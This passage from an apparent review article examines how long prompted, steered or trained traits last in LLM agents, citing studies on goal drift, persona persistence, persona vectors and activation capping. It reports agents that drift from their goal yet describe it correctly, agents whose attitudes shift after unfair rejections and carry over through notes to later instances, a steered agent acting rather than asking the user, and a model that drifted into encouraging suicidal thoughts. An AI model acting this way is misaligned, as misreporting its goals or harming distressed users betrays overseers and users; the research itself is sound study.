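The bold and cautious personas still made a clear difference after 60 rounds of feedback. The bold agents kept choosing high locations even though the predator attacked them in more than half of the rounds. But they also earned the most points, so the feedback did not penalize boldness overall. The cautious agents are a better test of whether feedback overturns a trait, because they still chose lower locations even though they earned about a third less than agents without a persona.

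The label "cautious" is a little misleading, since that persona's instructions were to pick the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses equally. The researchers had tried two personas that explicitly favoured safety, but dropped them because every agent with either one chose location 1 in all 120 rounds. These dropped runs are some of the clearest evidence that a trait can last through a long series of choices. They also show how a trait can keep an agent from getting feedback that might change it. An agent that never leaves location 1 never learns what the other locations are like, just as a coding agent that avoids every large change never finds out which ones would have been safe.

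Playing with a partner weakened the personas somewhat. Pairs started about 2.3 locations apart, and on average the more cautious member moved 0.67 locations towards its partner, while the bolder one moved 0.36. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the researchers labelled the members by their solo averages, and an agent with an unusually low average will tend to choose higher next time, whoever its partner is.

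Okada and colleagues traced how players adjusted from one round to the next. After an attack, humans in the same game moved back about 0.36 of a location more than they did after a success, compared with only 0.04 for the agents. The agents also responded much less to how far they were from their partner. But the researchers averaged the persona's effect over each phase of the game, so its size in round 5 or round 115 is unknown. It could be calculated from the recorded choices, since agents with and without a persona played the same solo game.

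The prompts averaged only about 3,600 tokens, so the persona was always close to the decision, as in the 102 days of trading described earlier. The results also come from one model playing a game in which the persona applied to every choice, whereas caution does not affect many of a coding agent's steps.

### Changed statements and changed actions

Unpleasant or repetitive work might also change an agent, even if no one argues against its instructions. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that they were workers on a team that summarised technical documents. In half of the 3,680 sessions, a manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". Hall and Nguyen also varied the pay,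 the manager's tone and whether the agent might be shut down for poor work. Each agent then answered questions about its political attitudes.

After repeated rejections, the models expressed less faith in the system and agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The change was at most about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it still amounted to 0.6 standard deviations, which suggests that its answers varied little between sessions. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference.

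*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* also tested whether the change could outlast the context, using 320 follow-up sessions. Agents wrote short notes for future versions of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. The new agents' attitudes shifted in the same direction if the note came from an agent whose work the manager had repeatedly rejected. The notes rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions. Many harnesses keep such notes or summaries, so a change in manner could survive compaction even if the summary doesn't mention it directly.

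None of these agents had an induced trait, and the researchers measured only what the agents said in surveys and short texts. They did not test whether the agents then worked less carefully, but planned to do so later. Some agents wrote that they seemed to be in an experiment, and the expected answer was fairly easy to guess because the survey about unions followed a series of unfair rejections. The sessions with rejections were also longer, although the work on length and content gives little reason to think a few extra rounds alone would matter.

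*PTCBENCH* did induce traits, but it also relied on models' self-reports. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to have a high, medium or low level of a trait. It answered a personality questionnaire, read that it had been through an event such as a divorce, and then answered the questionnaire again. Most of the trait's effect on the answers remained. The difference between the high and low versions shrank by about an eighth for extraversion (from 31.7 points to 27.7) and by about a fifth for neuroticism (from 41.6 to 32.8). Inducing a trait even seemed to reduce the event's effect on the answers. Without an induced trait, the model's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points after the divorce, compared with 3.3 in the high-extraversion version.

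The prompt told the model to take the event into account, so a change in its answers came partly from following that instruction. The agents built with AutoGen and CAMEL also only filled in the questionnaire. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by 16 to 18 points after the prompt described a job loss or graduation, but this is not evidence that an agent told it had lost its job would test fewer edits.

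In the fund simulation, Arike and colleagues measured the agents' actions and also asked them, at the end of their runs, what goal they were following. The answers broadly matched the drift scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right goal. But after the longest profit phases without pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku yet named a wrong goal less often. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, several newer models correctly identified the goal and still kept the wrong shares. So an agent may still state its goal correctly after it has stopped following it.

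Asking an agent about its goal can also remind it of that goal and change what it does next. In one run, GPT-4o answered that its goal was to cut emissions, decided to review its investments and then recommended selling two of the most polluting companies, which it had kept until then. Similarly, asking a coding agent mid-run whether it is still being cautious may make it more cautious for the rest of the run.

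## Whether the method of inducing a trait affects how long it lasts

Nearly all the experiments described so far put the trait or goal in a prompt. A developer can instead add a steering vector to the model's activations or train the trait into its weights. Compaction can't delete a trait induced either way, and the trait can't get lost among the code and error logs added to the context. That is a good reason to expect it to last longer than a prompted trait, but steering and training can fail in other ways.

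### Where the trait is held

When the trait is in a prompt, the model has to read the instruction at every step and apply it to whatever it is doing, which makes prompts flexible. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) explains that attention recomputes the effect of earlier text for each new question, while a stored change to the activations is one fixed average. The same instruction to be cautious can therefore lead an agent to test an edit at one step and copy a file before deleting it at another. But the instruction also competes with everything else in the context. Its effect should fade gradually while the text is there, and may vanish suddenly if the harness removes the text.

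A steering vector has the same strength at every step, so the trait should last as long as the software keeps adding the vector. However, the strength doesn't drop when the model already shows enough of the trait, and each steered output becomes part of the context for the next step. If steering makes the text slightly worse, the damage can build up. One would therefore expect the trait to last but the quality of the work to decline.

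Training changes the default assistant. An agent that reverts to its default would return to the trained character, so the trait should recover after a disruption. The main risk is that the trait appears only in situations like those in the training examples. A model that learned caution from chats might not apply it to shell commands at any step of a task. To measure the trait's effect, a researcher has to compare the trained model with the same model before training.

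### How persona vectors work

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied it to 50 behaviours. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that asked for it and five that asked for the opposite or for neutral behaviour. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in a layer near the middle of the model. The vector v is the difference between the two averages:

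v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

During use, software adds the vector to the activation h in the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a negative α suppresses the trait. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could adjust the strength during a run. But it requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary text interfaces don't provide.

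Bas and Novak set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning (further training), but they report results only for prompting and steering. A judge model scored how strongly single answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
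| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for general tendencies, but much worse for characters that depend on specific knowledge. It also made answers less relevant to the question (an average of 44, against about 80 for prompted models) and less coherent (49 against about 88). These averages cover all trials, probably including some at steering strengths far beyond the useful range, so a well-tuned vector should reduce relevance and coherence less. The study measured how strongly each method works in one answer, not how long the effect lasts.

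### Steering over 20 turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, followed steered models for longer, though they induced topics rather than traits. They made Qwen3-8B bring a subject such as islands or textures into everything it wrote, and tested each method in 30 conversations of 20 turns. One method was a one-line system prompt. Another was a plain steering vector, calculated as a difference of averages, like a persona vector. Their own method filters such a vector to remove directions that also vary in texts about other subjects.

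A judge model checked whether each reply included the topic and was at least somewhat fluent. The table gives the averages for the first three and last three turns. The last column is the share of the topic effect that remained, calculated against the model with no induced topic:

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both | Topic effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91%, 71% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 71% | 78% |
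| Plain vector | 51%, 50% | 65%, 13% | 36%, 10% | 98% |
| Filtered vector | 95%, 98% | 98%, 83% | 93%, 80% | 103% |
| None | 2%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 2%, 2% | – |

As expected, the prompt lost about a fifth of its effect, while both vectors kept theirs but produced worse text. With the plain vector, the model got stuck in repetitive loops. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that some repetition is normal as a conversation grows. However, the unsteered model stayed fluent throughout, so length alone did not cause the loops. The software also stored the model's steered intermediate results from earlier turns and reused them, so the model was building on those results as well as on the steered text.

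It isn't clear that the filtered vector ended up better than the prompt. The final figures of 80% and 71% each come from about 90 replies on five topics, so the difference could be due to chance. Xenos and colleagues also chose the steering strengths by how well they worked on the first turn, and a weaker plain vector might have stayed fluent for longer. Replies were limited to 300 tokens, so even 20 turns made a short context for an agent. Also, a model can mention islands in almost any reply, whereas caution matters only at some steps in a task.

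### Five vectors in an agent

Steering can change an agent's tool calls as well as its text. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent built on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in 50 scenarios covering coding, research, communication and data analysis. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help, and each run lasted at most five turns.

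Yap used a more elaborate method than a difference of averages to make vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke the model's activations down into thousands of features. Yap then fitted a formula to predict from these features whether a prompt called for a high or low level of the trait, and converted the formula's weights back into a direction in the activations.

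Without steering, the agent mostly asked for help and never ran code. Three of the vectors changed this considerably:

| Vector | Asks the user | Searches the web | Runs code | Tool calls in 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 111 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 6% | 88% | 5% | 213 |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 87 |

Even the deference vector made the agent ask the user less often. Each of the five vectors changed some other measure at least as much as its own trait, and Yap concludes that they mostly changed one shared tendency to act instead of asking. Steering one trait in this model would probably change others too.

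The scoring exaggerates this overlap because it counted an agent as autonomous if it never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on this score, but mainly because the agent stopped asking questions, without doing more work. The evidence for a shared tendency comes from the other three vectors, which increased the number of useful tool calls.

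A vector that lasts for a whole run is useful only if it affects the relevant action. Of the five traits, risk-taking is the closest to the cautious engineer's. Yap's formula predicted it from the activations as well as it predicted eagerness to use tools (R² of about 0.79 for both), but adding the risk-taking vector only suppressed tool calls. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that vectors based on descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers but not choices.

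The timing of the steering also mattered. A model first processes the text in its context and then writes its output one token at a time. Yap added the autonomy vector during one or both of these stages, and measured the change in the number of tool calls other than questions to the user:

| When the software adds the vector | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| While the model reads and writes | 1.01 |
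| Only while it reads | 0.61 |
| Only while it writes | 0.02 |

The model seems to choose between acting and asking while it processes its input. In a long task, the vector would therefore have to stay on while the model processes each new tool result. Applying it only while the model generates output might not change what the agent does next. This may not apply to every model, because three quarters of this model's layers compress earlier text into a running state instead of using standard attention.

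Strength was also hard to set. The autonomy vector worked at strengths of 2 and 3, but at 5 the agent made no tool calls in any scenario. Yap reports totals for whole runs, so the results don't show whether the effect was weaker in the fifth turn than in the first.

### Activation capping

An ordinary steering vector adds the same push whether or not the model needs it. Activation capping, a method from *The Assistant Axis*, acts only when the model moves too far from its default assistant. If a is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, then h·a is the activation's position on it. With τ as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

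h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·a) × a

For example, suppose τ is 4. An activation at position 6 stays there, while one at position 1 moves up by 3 to reach 4. A steering vector that always added 3 would also move the second activation to 4, but it would move the first to 9 even though it was already above τ.

Capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior.

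But capping protects the default assistant, so it could work against an induced trait. Flippant and bitter traits lie far from the default end of the axis, and the cap would push the model back whenever they became strong. The same study found that moving activations slightly away from the default made models more willing to take on a role fully. Capping would probably weaken a cautious engineer persona less, since methodical and conscientious characters are already close to the default.

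A similar rule can induce a behaviour instead of protecting the default. In *DIAL* (2026), a small added network takes an instruction as input and computes a direction and a threshold for every token. The network changes the activation only if the activation falls short of the threshold. With Gemma 2 9B, this raised compliance with instructions about a whole reply, such as its format or length, from 17% to 73%, compared with 81% for a prompt. When a specific word had to appear in a specific place, compliance was 10.5%, compared with 89.5% for a prompt. These results are for single replies, but they suggest that steering works better for a general manner than for a specific action, so an instruction such as "test after every edit" may work better as text.

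### Training a character into the model

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, impulsive and loving ones, into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in character, and they trained each small model to prefer those answers to its own. In a second stage, each small model wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on these texts.

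The researchers then tried to make the models break character by adding instructions such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They assessed the replies with software trained to recognise the 11 characters. Models given the character in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Models trained to have the character kept it best on average.

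This is good evidence that training changed the model's default character, but weaker evidence that the character resists pressure. A prompted model that drops its character when asked to answer "naturally" is following the request. A trained model can follow the same request and keep its character, because that character is now its natural manner.

A second test is more relevant to long tasks. The original model answered a question in its ordinary manner, and the user then said "Tell me more" to the trained model, which read that answer as its own. The trait had to reappear after text written without it, much as it would in an agent that had slipped into its default manner. The table shows how well the software identified the intended character, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

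| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The recovery fits the prediction for training, but the models had to overcome only one ordinary reply rather than fifty. Prompted and steered models were not given this test, so it can't show whether trained models recover better than they do. The software also had to pick one of the 11 characters, with no option for the default assistant, so a faint trace of the right character could have been enough for it to pick correctly. None of the tests used tools, and Maiya and colleagues leave agent tasks to later work.

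### Training a model to follow its persona prompt

Training can also make a model better at following a persona that stays in its prompt. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. A larger model judged whether each line fitted the persona, and the training rewarded lines that did. A conversation's score is the share of the trained model's lines that fit.

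| Role | Version | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Before training | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient | After training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Student | Before training | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Student | After training | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Chat partner | Before training | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Chat partner | After training | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

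Before training, only the patient clearly faded. Each score averages a whole conversation, so it understates the late decline. If the first 40 lines of the longest conversations scored the same as the 40-line conversations, the last 20 lines averaged about 0.44 before training and 0.86 after it. Training therefore seems to have prevented most of the fading, though these figures are rough because there were only about ten conversations at each length.

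The type of training mattered a lot. After ordinary training on example conversations, the patient scored 0.52 at 60 lines, slightly below the untrained model. After KTO, a method that learns from lines labelled good or bad, it scored 0.17. So a developer can't assume that a trait will last just because it came from training.

The high scores are also somewhat doubtful. The model that supplied the rewards apparently also judged the results, so the patient may have learned to produce what that model scores highly. On other qualities, GPT-4o mini rated the trained patient's conversations 50% for coherence and 40% for adaptivity, and a patient who hardly responds to the therapist could stay in character quite easily.

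The untrained models provide more evidence of carry-over. In conversations of up to 300 lines, Llama and Mistral became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the lines that departed from the persona were consistent with one another. If so, the models had taken on a different character, which their earlier lines helped to sustain.

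### Which predictions have had a long test

| Method | Expected over a long run | Longest test | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gradual fading | 300 lines (about 150 rounds), by Abdulhai and colleagues | Chat without tools |
| Steering | Lasting trait, declining work | 20 turns, by Xenos and colleagues | Topics in chat without tools |
| Training with no persona prompt | Recovery after a disruption | 2 turns, by Maiya and colleagues | Chat without tools |
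| Training with a persona prompt | Less fading than with the prompt alone | 60 lines, by Abdulhai and colleagues | Chat without tools |

Only the prediction about prompts has been tested over more than 100 rounds. The 20-turn results support the prediction about steering, but the only steered agent with tools ran for at most five turns. For training, the evidence that a trait comes back without a prompt covers only one follow-up reply. None of these studies induced the same trait in the same agent by all three methods and followed it through a long task, so it is still unknown which method would keep a coding agent cautious for longest.
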